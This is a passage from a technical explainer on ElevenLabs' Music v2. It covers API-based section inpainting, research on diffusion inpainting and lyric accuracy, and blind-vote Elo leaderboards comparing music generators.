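Composer generates several takes of a verse or chorus so the user can compare them and keep the best. By contrast, a developer who changes one line of a plan made only of new sections and resubmits it gets a new version of the entire song. The Music v1 API accepted a seed, a number that makes repeated results more alike, but ElevenLabs didn't guarantee an exact match. Scenario also offers a seed for Music v2 and tells users that the same settings will reproduce the same track.

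Composer builds on the section regeneration that Music v2 had at launch, as Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs adds section-by-section song editing to ElevenMusic* (2026) points out. ElevenLabs doesn't say whether Composer writes composition plans internally, but Composer's controls do much of what those plans do and give musicians who don't write code a similar way to shape a song.

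## Regenerating one part of a finished song

According to Modrzejewski and colleagues, any edit to a recording must change what the user asked to change and preserve the rest. ElevenLabs promised that inpainting in Music v2 would let users regenerate one section while "leaving everything else exactly as it is".

In ElevenLabs' apps, a user selects a section and regenerates it. Developers using the API instead write the edit as a plan.

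### Replacing a bridge

Consider a 60-second song at 96 beats per minute with a weak bridge from 35 to 50 seconds. The developer first needs a copy of the song on ElevenLabs' servers. According to ElevenLabs, they can either ask the API to store the song when they generate it or upload an audio file later. Either way, the API returns an ID for the song. The developer then writes a plan with three chunks:

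```
{"chunks": [
  {"song_id": "SONG_ID",
   "range": {"start_ms": 0, "end_ms": 35000}},
  {"text": "[Bridge]\nEvery signal turning green\nCarry me home",
   "duration_ms": 15000,
   "positive_styles": ["female voice", "soft piano", "96 BPM", "C major"],
   "negative_styles": ["drums"],
   "context_adherence": "high"},
  {"song_id": "SONG_ID",
   "range": {"start_ms": 50000, "end_ms": 60000}}
]}
```

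The first and last chunks are audio reference chunks, each of which inserts a slice of the stored song unchanged. The middle chunk is an ordinary generation chunk. The developer submits the plan and gets back a single 60-second file (35 + 15 + 10).

The generation chunk has a length but no start time, because the order of the chunks determines when it starts. The new bridge can therefore be longer or shorter than the old one. If it lasted 20 seconds, the ending would start at 55 seconds and the song would last 65. It makes sense to change the length by whole bars. At 96 BPM, with four beats to the bar, a bar lasts 2.5 seconds, so the 15-second bridge has six bars and the 20-second version has eight.

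The kept audio can also guide what the model generates. In one of ElevenLabs' examples, a developer keeps the first 50 seconds of a film trailer and regenerates the narrated outro with two styles, fewer than the six or seven the company recommends for early chunks. ElevenLabs advises leaving context_adherence on high for a smooth transition between old and new audio.

One plan can replace several passages. Each passage in the middle of a song needs kept audio on both sides, so the 30-chunk limit allows up to 14 separate replacements, with 15 kept slices around them.

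When Music v2 reached the API, ElevenLabs added optional word timings for uploaded songs, which make it easier to place a cut between words. ElevenLabs' *Upload Music*, an API reference from June 2026, also describes an option to create a composition plan from the uploaded recording, which helps with planning an edit. At that time an upload cost as much as generating a song, and ElevenLabs still charged half that price if its copyright check found protected material.

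### Extending a song and making a loop

The same two kinds of chunk can make a song longer. ElevenLabs starts with a 60-second techno track, keeps the part from 10 to 50 seconds and adds a new 30-second intro and a new 30-second outro, for a total of 100 seconds. It drops the first and last ten seconds of the original, presumably because the old opening and ending would sound odd in the middle of a longer piece.

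To make a loop, ElevenLabs takes a five-second slice of acoustic guitar, uses it twice and generates three seconds of "glue" between the copies. The file lasts 13 seconds, but the loop is just the first eight, one copy plus the glue, because the model generated the glue to lead back into the start of the slice. Repeating the whole file would put the end of the second copy directly against the start of the first.

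### Guiding new music with old audio

A developer can also guide a generation chunk with a conditioning reference, a slice of up to 30 seconds from a stored song, and choose one of four strengths: low, medium (the default), high or xhigh. Music v2 then generates new audio that shares the slice's musical characteristics, without putting any of the slice itself into the song.

In the API, an audio reference chunk copies audio into the song. Despite the similar name, the app's Audio Reference feature only guides the style, like a conditioning reference. ElevenLabs says the feature influences the overall sound, production, instruments, tempo and mood, but warns that it is unreliable for changing genre, such as turning a jazz track into rap.

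To keep a chorus, a developer would use an audio reference chunk. To add a second chorus that resembles the first but has new words, they would generate a chunk and condition it on the first chorus. To make a new song in the style of an old one, they would condition the first chunk on the old song, because that chunk influences all the later ones.

ElevenLabs gives different length limits for uploaded references. Mulliner's *Introducing References* gives a range of 10 seconds to 5 minutes, while the company's app guides give a maximum of about 30 seconds. Both could be right if the software accepts a long track but uses only an excerpt.

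### The shortest possible edit

A generated chunk must last at least three seconds. Most sung words take well under a second, so a user can't replace just one word. To change "green" to "gold" in the bridge above, the developer would have to regenerate at least three seconds and include the neighbouring words in the text. The model would sing those words again, perhaps with different timing or melody.

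Kept slices can be much shorter, down to 50 milliseconds. This suggests a workaround that ElevenLabs doesn't describe. The developer could store the version with the regenerated phrase, then write another plan that takes only the new word from it and everything else from the original. Both joins would be hard to hide because they would fall in the middle of a sung line.

Music v1 may have allowed finer edits than v2. ElevenLabs' announcement of the v1 inpainting API advertised changes to "lyrics or short phrases". The v1 plan format also had a field for excluding ranges from a reused section, which the chunks in Music v2 lack.

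### Who can use inpainting

ElevenLabs opened its general music API to all paying customers in August 2025, according to its *Changelog* (2025), but limited inpainting in the API to enterprise customers with special access. In June 2026, it still limited uploading songs and reusing sections in a v1 plan to these customers. *Class MusicCompositionRequest*, the documentation for Glitch9's third-party developer kit, lists the same restriction for storing a generated song. Customers without this access could regenerate a section in the app but not through their own software.

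The current inpainting guide covers Music v2 and v2.5 and lists no enterprise requirement. ElevenLabs offers the music API to paid subscribers, so any paying developer can probably edit songs that the model generated. It is less clear whether ElevenLabs has also lifted the restriction on uploads, so a developer who needs uploads should check first. In autumn 2026, ElevenLabs raised the upload limit from 20 to 100 songs per user per day.

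Enterprise customers who use Zero Retention Mode, a privacy setting for music requests, can't store songs for inpainting. The API rejects any request that combines the two.

### How a diffusion model can fill a gap

ElevenLabs hasn't said which inpainting method Music v2 uses. Several published methods rely on diffusion.

In the simplest method, the software adds noise only where the new music should go. After each step, it restores the original latents everywhere else, in case the network changed them. The network still processes the kept music at every step, so it can fit the new part to the music on both sides.

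Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *MusicWeaver*, present a version of this method for a system that generates music from an editable song plan. The software starts with:

z_T = (1 − m) z_old + m ε

After each step, it applies the replacement rule:

z_(τ−1) = (1 − m) z_old + m z̃_(τ−1)

- z_old is the original song's latents.
- m is the mask, which is 1 where the software may change the music and 0 everywhere else.
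- ε is random noise.
- τ counts the steps down from T to 0.
- z̃_(τ−1) is the network's proposal for the next version of the whole passage.
- z_(τ−1) is the version that the software actually keeps.

Suppose one number in the original latents is 0.8 and the network outputs 0.65 in its place. If that number belongs to the verse, m is 0 and the rule gives 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.65 = 0.8. If it belongs to the bridge, m is 1 and the result is 0.65.

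The rule guarantees that the latents outside the mask never change. They match the original at the start, and every step resets them to the original regardless of the network's output. The same is true of each later edit, so a user could revise the bridge a hundred times without changing the latents of an unmasked verse.

However, the guarantee covers only the latents, not the audio decoded from them. The decoder uses several neighbouring latents to produce each moment of sound, so new latents in the bridge can slightly change the end of the verse before it. In MusicWeaver, this effect reaches 16 latents, or about 0.68 seconds, from the edge of the mask. MusicWeaver also widens the mask by a short transition band on each side to make the joins less noticeable. With the same decoder, a new bridge from 35 to 50 seconds could alter the kept audio from about 34.3 to 35 seconds and from 50 to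 50.7 seconds, and the transition bands would extend both ranges.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the sound outside the edited region changed over a series of edits. They compared MusicWeaver with three systems that edit music from written instructions. A lower number means less unwanted change.

| Number of edits | AUDIT | InstructME | MusicMagus | MusicWeaver | MusicWeaver, beyond the decoder's reach |
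|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.056 | 0.007 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.136 | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 8 | 0.211 | 0.196 | 0.171 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

After eight edits, the best of the other systems had changed the surrounding music about twelve times as much as MusicWeaver. The comparison favours MusicWeaver somewhat, because it received the exact region as a mask while the others had to follow a text instruction that named the region. The researchers tested only instrumental music, so the results don't show how consistent a singer's voice stays across an edit.

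Keeping the old music intact doesn't ensure that the new part fits. The researchers scored edits on whether the new passage followed the instruction and how much of the change stayed inside the target region. MusicWeaver scored 72.6 out of 100 in one set of tests. Without the transition band the score fell to 69.2, so giving up a little of the old audio at the edges improved the edit overall. The score fell further, to 67.2, without training on examples with masked gaps. In a separate comparison of small harmony changes, MusicWeaver scored less than two points below each of the three other systems.

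### Using the rest of the song as a guide

Long gaps are harder to fill than short ones. A model can join both edges smoothly and still lose the melody or rhythm in between, because the surrounding audio constrains the middle only indirectly. *Music Inpainting with Similarity-Guided Latent Diffusion* (Turland, Moliner and Välimäki, 2026) says this becomes a problem at about 300 milliseconds, which is one-fiftieth the length of a 15-second bridge.

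Their November 2026 study builds on diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which steers the network instead of overwriting its results. At each step, the software compares the network's current estimate of the finished music with the original outside the gap, then adjusts the whole passage to reduce the difference. This also changes the music in the gap, because the network has learned how the parts of a piece relate to each other.

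The new method, SimDPS, adds a guide for the gap itself. The software searches the rest of the song for a passage whose surroundings resemble those of the gap. In simplified form, it then tries to reduce:

D = a ‖y − x̂‖² (outside the gap) + b ‖g − x̂‖² (inside the gap)

- x̂ is the network's current estimate of the finished music.
- y is the original music.
- g is the matching passage from elsewhere in the song.
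- a and b set how strongly each part counts. With b = 0, the method is plain DPS.

One version, SimDPS-Solo, uses the single best match. The other, SimDPS-Multi, uses the best 15, but only for the broad shape of the music and only in the early steps, so the matches don't constrain the details the network generates.

The researchers took 500 15-second excerpts from a public music collection and removed five seconds from a random point in each. They filled the gaps with ACE-Step 1.5, the open model described earlier, without a text prompt. For comparison, they tried DPS, RePaint (the model's own inpainting tool, named after an image-editing method), a direct copy of the best match, and a simple blend across the gap, which they expected to do badly.

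| Method | Timbre distance (lower is better) | Harmony similarity (higher is better) | Rhythm correlation (higher is better) | Error at the joins (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple blend | 135.5 | 0.924 | 0.70 | 2.57 |
| Copied match | 112.1 | 0.934 | 0.70 | 2.84 |
| RePaint | 194.3 | 0.887 | 0.58 | 2.82 |
| DPS | 105.6 | 0.928 | 0.72 | 1.98 |
| SimDPS-Solo | 103.8 | 0.936 | 0.73 | 1.72 |
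| SimDPS-Multi | 97.8 | 0.942 | 0.75 | 1.70 |

SimDPS-Multi had the best average on every measure, including two others that compare whole excerpts. The improvement is clearest at the joins. The harmony and rhythm scores are less informative, because even the simple blend came close to DPS on both.

RePaint's poor result may not show how well it works on a complete song. Turland and colleagues attribute the result to the 15-second excerpts, since RePaint's developers trained it on full-length songs.

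In a listening test, 23 volunteers rated how plausible each method sounded on six excerpts. They generally preferred SimDPS to DPS and RePaint, but copying was hard to beat when the song repeated itself closely, as in the electro-rock and metal excerpts. SimDPS-Multi did better than copying in the reggae and pop excerpts, where the best match was weaker, but no better than DPS in the country excerpt. In a second test, 16 people gave usable ratings for two-second gaps in piano recordings. The version that followed the match most strictly had the highest average, but it had no consistent advantage when the match was poor.

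These results are most relevant to parts that repeat, such as a chorus, because the first chorus can guide the repair of a damaged second one. A bridge often occurs only once, and a songwriter who dislikes it doesn't want a close copy of the verse in its place. Music v2 users can also describe the new part in text, which the study didn't include. They can get similar guidance by choosing a conditioning reference from the same song, although ElevenLabs may implement this quite differently from the study.

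### Does everything else stay exactly the same?

ElevenLabs' promise is plausible for most of the song, because the API already has the stored recording and copying part of it is technically easy. The company is less definite about the app. It writes that the Generate button "creates a new version of the song" with all the user's edits, which doesn't specify how much of the old audio the software reuses.

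If any of the kept audio changes, it is most likely to be at the edges of the regenerated part. Copying the old recording right up to the cut preserves it exactly but may leave an audible join, while blending or regenerating the edges makes the join smoother but changes a little of the kept audio. ElevenLabs hasn't published measurements that show which method Music v2 uses.

A developer can check whether the kept parts are identical by lining up the old and new files and subtracting one from the other. If they are, the result is silent everywhere outside the bridge. The test needs WAV files, because MP3 compression discards some detail and can itself create small differences.

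Even a perfect copy can sound wrong next to new music. The last chord of the old bridge may still be echoing at 50 seconds, and the kept ending includes that echo. If the new bridge finishes on a different chord, listeners may hear the old one faintly underneath. Moving the cut to a quieter moment would help.

Small errors in tempo matter too. If the new bridge ran at 97 BPM instead of 96, its six bars would take 14.85 seconds instead of 15, and the ending would come in 0.15 seconds late, about a quarter of a beat. The key could also drift, and the kept ending can't change to match.

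The singer may change as well. "Female voice" describes many singers, so the model has to infer the particular voice from the surrounding audio. A conditioning reference that contains the singer might help, but ElevenLabs doesn't list the singer's identity among the things Audio Reference influences. Listening to the last line before the bridge and the first line of the bridge together can reveal a change before you accept a new version.

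Repeated edits could add further small changes at the edges. Each audio reference chunk has its own song ID, so a developer can limit these changes by taking each part from the version where it first appeared, for example the verses from the original song and the bridge from the third attempt.

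## Vocals, languages, genre changes and sound effects

### From opera to heavy metal and back

A user can ask Music v2 for a change of genre in an ordinary prompt. On its product page for the model, ElevenLabs shows the prompt for a track called "Afterglow", which asks for alternative R&B at 160 BPM and then a switch to reggaeton in the second verse. A prompt doesn't fix the moment of the switch, so a composition plan is the better choice when timing matters. Here is an untested example:

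```
{"chunks": [
  {"text": "[Aria]\nNight of iron, hear me calling\nCarry me over the sea",
   "duration_ms": 24000,
   "positive_styles": ["dramatic opera", "powerful soprano",
     "string orchestra", "slow half-time feel", "120 BPM",
     "D minor", "simple rising melody"],
   "negative_styles": [],
   "context_adherence": "high"},
  {"text": "[Metal]\n{drum fill}\nBreak the anchor, burn the harbour\nNothing is holding me now",
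   "duration_ms": 24000,
   "positive_styles": ["heavy metal", "powerful soprano",
     "distorted guitar riffs", "double bass drums", "120 BPM",
     "D minor", "guitars echo the aria melody"],
   "negative_styles": ["gentle", "strings only"],
   "context_adherence": "low"},
  {"text": "[Aria Returns]\nNight of iron, hear me calling\nCarry me over the sea",
   "duration_ms": 24000,
   "positive_styles": ["dramatic opera", "powerful soprano",
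     "string orchestra", "slow half-time feel", "120 BPM",
     "D minor", "opening melody returns"],
   "negative_styles": ["drum kit", "electric guitar"],
   "context_adherence": "medium"}
]}
```

Each chunk lasts 12 bars. The half-time feel makes the opera seem to move at 60 BPM while the underlying beat stays at 120, so the drums can enter without a change of tempo.

The context_adherence settings are a compromise. A high setting might keep too much of the opera in the metal section. A low setting lets that section depart from the opera, but Scenario warns that it may then sound like a different song. The returning aria has only the metal section next to it, so a high setting there could carry the guitars into the ending. The opening styles also influence every later chunk, which should help the opera return but may weaken the metal. The first chunk's list of styles to avoid is empty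 because ElevenLabs' guide doesn't cover whether an instruction to leave out guitars would also affect later chunks.

ElevenLabs promises that such a track keeps its "musical coherence" but doesn't define the term. At least four things could hold the song together:

| What stays the same | How the plan asks for it | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Key | D minor in every chunk | Compare the home note of each section |
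| Tempo | 120 BPM in every chunk | Count the beat across both changes |
| Singer | The same voice description | Compare the vocals by ear or with voice-recognition software |
| Theme | Repeated lyrics and a request for the opening melody | Compare the notes of the two arias |

A song doesn't need all four. The "Afterglow" prompt specifies a deep, cracking voice at first and a female voice after the switch, so ElevenLabs' idea of coherence can't always require the same singer.

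A theme can also change when it returns and still be recognisable. *YuE2* gives the example of a verse built on two low notes followed by two higher ones. The chorus repeats this pattern an octave higher, with longer notes at the ends of phrases. A metal section could change an aria's melody in much the same way.

There is little independent evidence on genre changes. The YouTube reviewer MattVidPro published a hands-on review on 28 May 2026, two days after the release. According to a written summary on jc-aiwiki, he found Music v2 "pretty impressive", better than Music v1 and closer to Suno. The changes of genre, voice and language within a single track impressed him most. However, that track seems to have been ElevenLabs' own advertisement. The company described it as unedited, one-shot output, but could still have picked the best of many attempts.

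His main criticism of every music generator he has heard is that the songs sound "made on the fly", as if nobody had thought through how the parts relate, though this is less noticeable in some genres. He suggests that models should work out a song's structure before generating the audio. The YuE2 experiment described earlier offers some support. Experts preferred the melody of the version with a written score in 44.0% of judgments and the melody of the version without one in 29.5%. Music v2 may already do some of this planning, so his explanation of what he heard remains a guess.

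### Fast rap and dense lyrics

Syllables per second are a rough measure of how demanding the promised fast rap is. The first verse of the pop song in ElevenLabs' developer guide has about 40 syllables in 16 seconds, or 2.5 per second, and its chorus has about 21 in the same time. *Multi-parametric analysis of speech timing in inter-talker identical twin pairs* cites faster averages for spontaneous speech, about four to five syllables per second.

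| Delivery | Syllables per second |
|---|---|
| Chorus of ElevenLabs' example | 1.3 |
| First verse of ElevenLabs' example | 2.5 |
| Spontaneous speech | 4 to 5 |
| One syllable on every sixteenth note at 120 BPM | 8 |
| Ricky Brown's 2005 rap record | 14.1 |

Brown, who performs as NoClue, rapped 723 syllables in 51.27 seconds. At 120 BPM, that would be about seven syllables per beat. Some song generators work with a much narrower range. *JAM* (2025), a report on a small model that uses a time for each word, includes guidelines that normally give a one-syllable word a quarter to three-quarters of a beat, which allows at most eight such words per second at 120 BPM.

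Fast syllables also get less detail in compressed audio. In a system with 25 latents per second, each latent covers 40 milliseconds, so a syllable sung at the pace of ElevenLabs' verse gets ten latents and one at Brown's pace gets fewer than two. With so few latents, a small error can blur a consonant or merge two words. ElevenLabs hasn't published Music v2's latent rate.

A plan for fast rap needs enough words as well as a style such as "fast rap". Since each chunk has a fixed length, the amount of text largely determines the pace. At eight syllables per second, a 16-second verse needs 128 syllables, more than three times as many as the pop verse. The model has to stretch words or leave pauses if there are too few syllables, and rush or drop words if there are too many.

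Generated words can also fall out of time with the beat. *BARS* (Cho, Martel and Koh, 2026) describes a model from the music software company BandLab that generates a rap vocal for an existing instrumental. When the instrumental had a strong influence, the model sometimes skipped or repeated words to stay in rhythm. Reducing that influence made the lyrics more accurate but the rhythm worse. The problem grew when the amount of text didn't suit the length of the instrumental.

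Their remedy steers the network towards roughly the right place in the lyrics at each moment. If a passage has N frames of audio and L units of text, frame i gives more weight to text around position i × L / N. With 750 frames and 600 characters, for example, frame 375 gives more weight to text around character 300. This is only a preference, so the rapper can still pause or hold a word.

### Measuring wrong words

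Researchers usually measure lyric accuracy with word error rate. They transcribe the vocal with speech-recognition software, compare the transcript with the intended lyrics and calculate:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the lyrics

Suppose the lyric is "I count the minutes till the morning comes around again" and the transcript reads "I count minutes till the the mourning comes around again". One "the" is missing, another appears twice and "mourning" has replaced "morning". Three errors in ten words give an error rate of 30%. But "morning" and "mourning" sound the same, so the singer may have made only two of the mistakes and the transcription software the third.

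Software errors matter even more with rap. Cho and colleagues therefore ran the same test on recordings by human rappers:

| Vocal | Missing words | Extra words | Wrong words | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rappers | 0.7% | 0.6% | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| BARS | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| BARS without the position guide | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| BARS without the guide or its lyric adapter | 5.3% | 7.4% | 25.0% | 37.7% |

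The lyric adapter is a small network that converts the text into a form the audio network can use more easily. The full model matched the human total but still skipped and repeated slightly more words. Word error rate also ignores timing, so a vocal with every word correct could be badly off the beat. Checking word times against a regular grid wouldn't reliably detect this, since good rappers often place words early or late on purpose.

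*SongCraft* (Liu, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2026) tested another way to improve how a model from Meta sings words. English spelling is an unreliable guide to pronunciation, as "though" and "tough" show. SongCraft therefore receives each word together with its phonemes, the individual speech sounds in it. Earlier systems used separate sequences for text and phonemes, so the model had to infer which sounds belonged to which word.

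The researchers tested SongCraft on 945 songs kept out of its training data, and separated the vocals from the instruments before transcribing the vocals. SongCraft had a word error rate of 13.3%, compared with 19.3% for the open model LeVo, 31.8% for ACE-Step and 41.4% for YuE. The test songs came from Meta's own collection, which may have given SongCraft an advantage. In a listening test with 50 samples, music professionals also gave SongCraft the highest score for following the lyrics, 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.79 for LeVo.

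Liu and colleagues then trained versions of SongCraft with parts removed, which gives better evidence about the phonemes themselves:

| Version of SongCraft | Word error rate | Automatic musicality score |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 13.3% | 3.62 |
| Text and phonemes, but not matched word by word | 17.2% | 3.65 |
| Text only | 32.9% | 3.69 |
| Phonemes only | 91.1% | 3.74 |
| Full model without beat information | 10.5% | 3.44 |

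Adding phonemes to the text nearly halved the error rate, and matching them word by word reduced it further. Removing the beat information made the words clearer but the music less convincing, much as it did in BARS. The phonemes-only version had the highest musicality score in the table even though its lyrics were mostly unintelligible, so musicality scores are a poor guide to whether the words are clear.

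SongCraft was trained on 30-second segments with English vocals. Its test covered songs in general rather than fast rap, and didn't include Music v2. Several other studies compare lyric accuracy in commercial models but leave out ElevenLabs. They often use phoneme error rate, which counts wrong sounds instead of wrong words. In the *YuE2* tests, five versions of Suno had rates between 5.8% and 8.1%, while Mureka 9 had 11.7% and MiniMax Music 2.6 had 24.6%. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* compares its model with versions of the same three products.

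Results from different studies are hard to combine. *LeVo 2* (2026) reports a phoneme error rate of 8.55% for LeVo's successor, but the *YuE2* tests put it at 26.1%. The lyrics, the transcription software and the way testers choose between attempts can all affect the result. A fair test of Music v2 would therefore need to use the same lyrics for it and its competitors, including some fast rap. For now, the evidence of how well it raps comes from ElevenLabs' own examples.

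### Singing in other languages

On its product page, ElevenLabs promises lyrics, vocals and arrangements that "sound native to the language you're writing in". It names English, Spanish, French, German and Japanese "and many more". Someone who writes in an unlisted language, such as Korean or Hindi, can't tell from this how well Music v2 handles it, so a short trial is sensible before starting a full song.

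Composition plans accept styles only in English, so a Spanish verse would have Spanish lyrics in its text field and "Spanish female vocals" in its styles. Users can change languages during a song by putting each language in its own chunk.

A singer can pronounce every sound correctly and still seem foreign, for instance by putting a strong beat on a normally unstressed syllable. Japanese writing adds another problem because many kanji, the characters borrowed from Chinese, have more than one reading, and the right one depends on context.

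The API accepted the lyrics of Nishimura's Japanese pop song as he had written them, but he reported that the model misread some kanji, even though his styles for the sung sections asked for "natural Japanese pronunciation". He suggested rewriting such words in hiragana, the Japanese script that spells words by sound. He doesn't identify the misread characters or include a second version to show whether the change helped.

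The word 今日 in his chorus shows how the workaround should help. It is usually read *kyō*, "today", but it can also be read *konnichi*, "these days". *Kyō* has two beats and *konnichi* four, so the wrong reading would disrupt the melody as well as change the meaning. Writing the word in hiragana, as きょう, leaves only the first reading. The suggestion is plausible because hiragana gives the model information about pronunciation, as phonemes do in SongCraft.

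One 32-second song can't show how well Music v2 sings in Japanese generally, let alone in other languages. A more informative test would measure phoneme errors separately for each language, as *HeartMuLa* (2026), a report on a family of open music models, does. It reports error rates of 9% in English and 12% in Chinese for its own model. Native speakers would still have to judge accent and stress, because a transcript can be perfect even when both are wrong.

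### Sound effects and spoken voice

ElevenLabs also promised non-musical sound effects within a track in its launch announcement, and Wieduwilt mentions voiceovers as well in a report on the release. An effect such as thunder has to be recognisable and come at the right moment without drowning out the singer. The model could also turn the thunder into music, such as a drum roll.

Users can request a brief effect with a cue in curly braces:

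```
[Verse]
The storm came over the hill
{thunder}
And took the roof from the barn
```

The cue sets the order of events but not an exact time. If the thunder must come 12 seconds into an advertisement, the user can start a new chunk there and put the cue first, though the model may still place it slightly late. Continuous rain would go in the styles instead.

The cues written in braces in ElevenLabs' developer guide include a guitar solo, an instrumental break and "scratching". Scratching a record is the closest to a sound effect, but hip-hop DJs use it as an instrument, so the guide doesn't show how well the braces work for non-musical sounds such as thunder, a slamming door or traffic.

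It does include a full example of a spoken voice, in a 20-second advertisement with three chunks. The first is a five-second musical intro, the second is a ten-second chunk labelled "[Voiceover]" with two lines of advertising copy, and the third is a five-second musical ending. The styles for the middle chunk include a spoken voiceover, a confident male voice and background music, and "singing" is on the list of things to avoid. The copy has about 19 syllables, which would take four to five seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, leaving plenty of time for pauses.

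Nishimura's three pieces contained no spoken voice or non-musical effects, so the evidence for both abilities comes from ElevenLabs. For an advertisement that needs exact wording, it may be safer to generate an instrumental track and add the voice separately. The producer can then correct a word or change the voice's volume without regenerating the music.

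## How listeners rate Music v2

The best evidence of Music v2's quality comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its evaluators compare pairs of tracks without knowing which model made them. On tracks with vocals, the evaluators preferred Music v2 about as often as Music v1 and much less often than Suno's latest model. But in an earlier test of instrumental music, different voters rated Music v2 higher than Music v1.

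### A blind choice between two tracks

An evaluator hears two tracks that different models generated from the same prompt and picks one. The website hides the models' names until after the vote and requires at least 10 seconds of listening to each track, according to Artificial Analysis' *Music Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Members of the public can still vote on the site, but only votes from private evaluators whom the company has validated now affect the scores.

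The prompts come from a fixed collection and from users, whose suggestions must be 25 to 200 characters long and pass a review. Each model gets one attempt per prompt, so nobody can submit the best of several takes. Tracks last about three minutes, or as close to that as the model allows. In the vocal test, each model writes its own lyrics.

Artificial Analysis adjusts the volume of each track so that none can win just by being louder. Its target is −16 LUFS, a unit of average loudness, so it lowers a track at −10 LUFS by 6 decibels. It raises quiet tracks, but only until their highest peak reaches −1 decibel, to prevent distortion. A track that starts at −20 LUFS with a peak at −3 decibels can therefore rise by only 2 decibels, to −18 LUFS. The company's only other change is to convert every track to the same MP3 format.

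### From votes to win rates

Artificial Analysis calculates its Elo scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise comparisons. It gives each music model one number and assumes that the gap between two numbers determines how often one beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

- P(A beats B) is the probability that an evaluator prefers A's track.
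- R_A and R_B are the two models' scores.
- 400 sets the scale. A larger number would make the same gap in scores mean a smaller difference in win rate.

Suppose A wins 64 of 100 votes against B. The score gap that best fits this result is 400 × log₁₀(64 / 36), or about 100 points. With many models, the software finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes. These scores can also be used to predict the win rate between two models that evaluators have rarely compared directly.

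Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 100 points to every score would leave every win rate unchanged. Artificial Analysis therefore fixes one model's score at 1000 and measures the others relative to it.

Artificial Analysis describes its scores as having an "Elo-like range" but doesn't specify a 400-point scale, so the 400 is an assumption. It is the usual choice, and the published margins of error support it. On a 400-point scale, a model that wins about half of its n votes should have a 95% margin of roughly 681 / √n points, which is 7.2 points for 8,962 votes and 14.6 for 2,170. Artificial Analysis's older leaderboards listed margins of 7 and 14 for ElevenLabs models with exactly those numbers of votes.

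### Songs with vocals

The table below shows the vocal leaderboard from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1* as of 3 November 2026. Each score has a margin of 18 points either way, except MiniMax Music 3.0's, which Artificial Analysis fixes at 1000. The last column applies the formula to Music v2.

| Model | Elo score | Predicted win rate of Music v2 against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suno v6 | 1144 | 31% |
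| Suno v6-mini | 1132 | 32% |
| Mureka V9.5 | 1102 | 36% |
| Mureka V9 | 1063 | 41% |
| Lyria 3.5 (Google) | 1051 | 43% |
| Lyria 3 Pro (Google) | 1048 | 43% |
| Music v2.5 | 1016 | 48% |
| Music v2 | 1002 | – |
| MiniMax Music 3.0 | 1000 | 50% |
| Music v1 | 999 | 50% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 998 | 51% |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 990 | 52% |
| Melodia v3 | 964 | 55% |

Suno v6 is rated 142 points above Music v2. Dividing the gap by 400 gives 0.355, and 10^0.355 is about 2.26, so Music v2 should win 1 / 3.26 of the votes, or 31%. A single example in which one model sounds far better is therefore weak evidence of how the two compare overall.

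Music v2 leads Music v1 by only 3 points. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on that difference is √(18² + 18²), or about 25 points. The true difference could be anything from a 22-point deficit to a 28-point lead, which corresponds to a win rate between 47% and 54%. The same calculation puts Music v2's win rate against Suno v6 between 28% and 34%, so there is little doubt that the evaluators prefer Suno v6.

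Music v2.5 also has no clear lead over its predecessors. It is 14 points ahead of Music v2 and 17 ahead of Music v1, but both leads are within the margin of error and imply a win rate of about 52%. Each model has about 3,200 votes, and confirming a 14-point lead would take more than three times as many. ElevenLabs may be right to call Music v2.5 its best music model, but any improvement that evaluators noticed is small.

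These scores give little support to the promise of better vocals in Music v2, but they don't disprove it. Evaluators judge the whole track, so weaker lyrics or melodies could offset better singing. The promise also covered "every genre", and an overall score can't show whether vocals improved in each one. The separate scores that Artificial Analysis calculates for genres with enough votes would be more informative.

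### Instrumental music

Music v2 did better against Music v1 on Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard*. The scores are from 23 September 2026, with Google's Lyria 2 fixed at 1000.

| Model | Elo score | Margin | Predicted win rate of Music v2 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mureka V9 | 1177 | 17 | 32% |
| Suno V5.5 | 1171 | 15 | 33% |
| Mureka V8 | 1143 | 13 | 37% |
| Suno V5 | 1137 | 14 | 38% |
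| StepAudio 3 Music | 1113 | 14 | 41% |
| Lyria 3 Pro | 1102 | 13 | 43% |
| Lyria 3.5 | 1085 | 14 | 45% |
| Suno V4.5 | 1065 | 20 | 48% |
| MiniMax Music 2.6 | 1063 | 13 | 48% |
| Music v2 | 1050 | 14 | – |
| MiniMax Music 2.5+ | 1035 | 14 | 52% |
| FUZZ-2.0 Raw | 1034 | 22 | 52% |
| FUZZ-1.1 Pro | 1014 | 22 | 55% |
| Music v1 | 1002 | 22 | 57% |
| Lyria 2 | 1000 | – | 57% |
| FUZZ-2.0 | 998 | 23 | 57% |

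Music v2's 48-point lead over Music v1 has a margin of error of about 26 points, so listeners would prefer it to v1 between 53% and 60% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that it makes better instrumental music than its predecessor. However, listeners preferred both Suno V5 and the newer V5.5 to Music v2 by clear margins.

By 21 November, Artificial Analysis had moved its instrumental test to v1.1, the same version as the vocal test, so the September instrumental scores come from an older version. They also don't include Suno v6 or Music v2.5, which were added to the instrumental leaderboard later.

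### Why the two leaderboards don't combine

The scores aren't good enough evidence to conclude that ElevenLabs improved the instruments in Music v2 but not the singing. The September leaderboard used votes from the public, while the November one used private evaluators. Artificial Analysis also changed its statistical method in October. For example, the margins now include the uncertainty in every other model's score, which makes them wider than before for the same number of votes.

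An older vocal leaderboard shows how much the results can shift between versions of the test. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* reproduces it, apparently from the period when Artificial Analysis ranked models by what its *Music Arena Leaderboard* calls "crowdsourced preferences". Three rivals appear both there and on the November leaderboard alongside Music v1:

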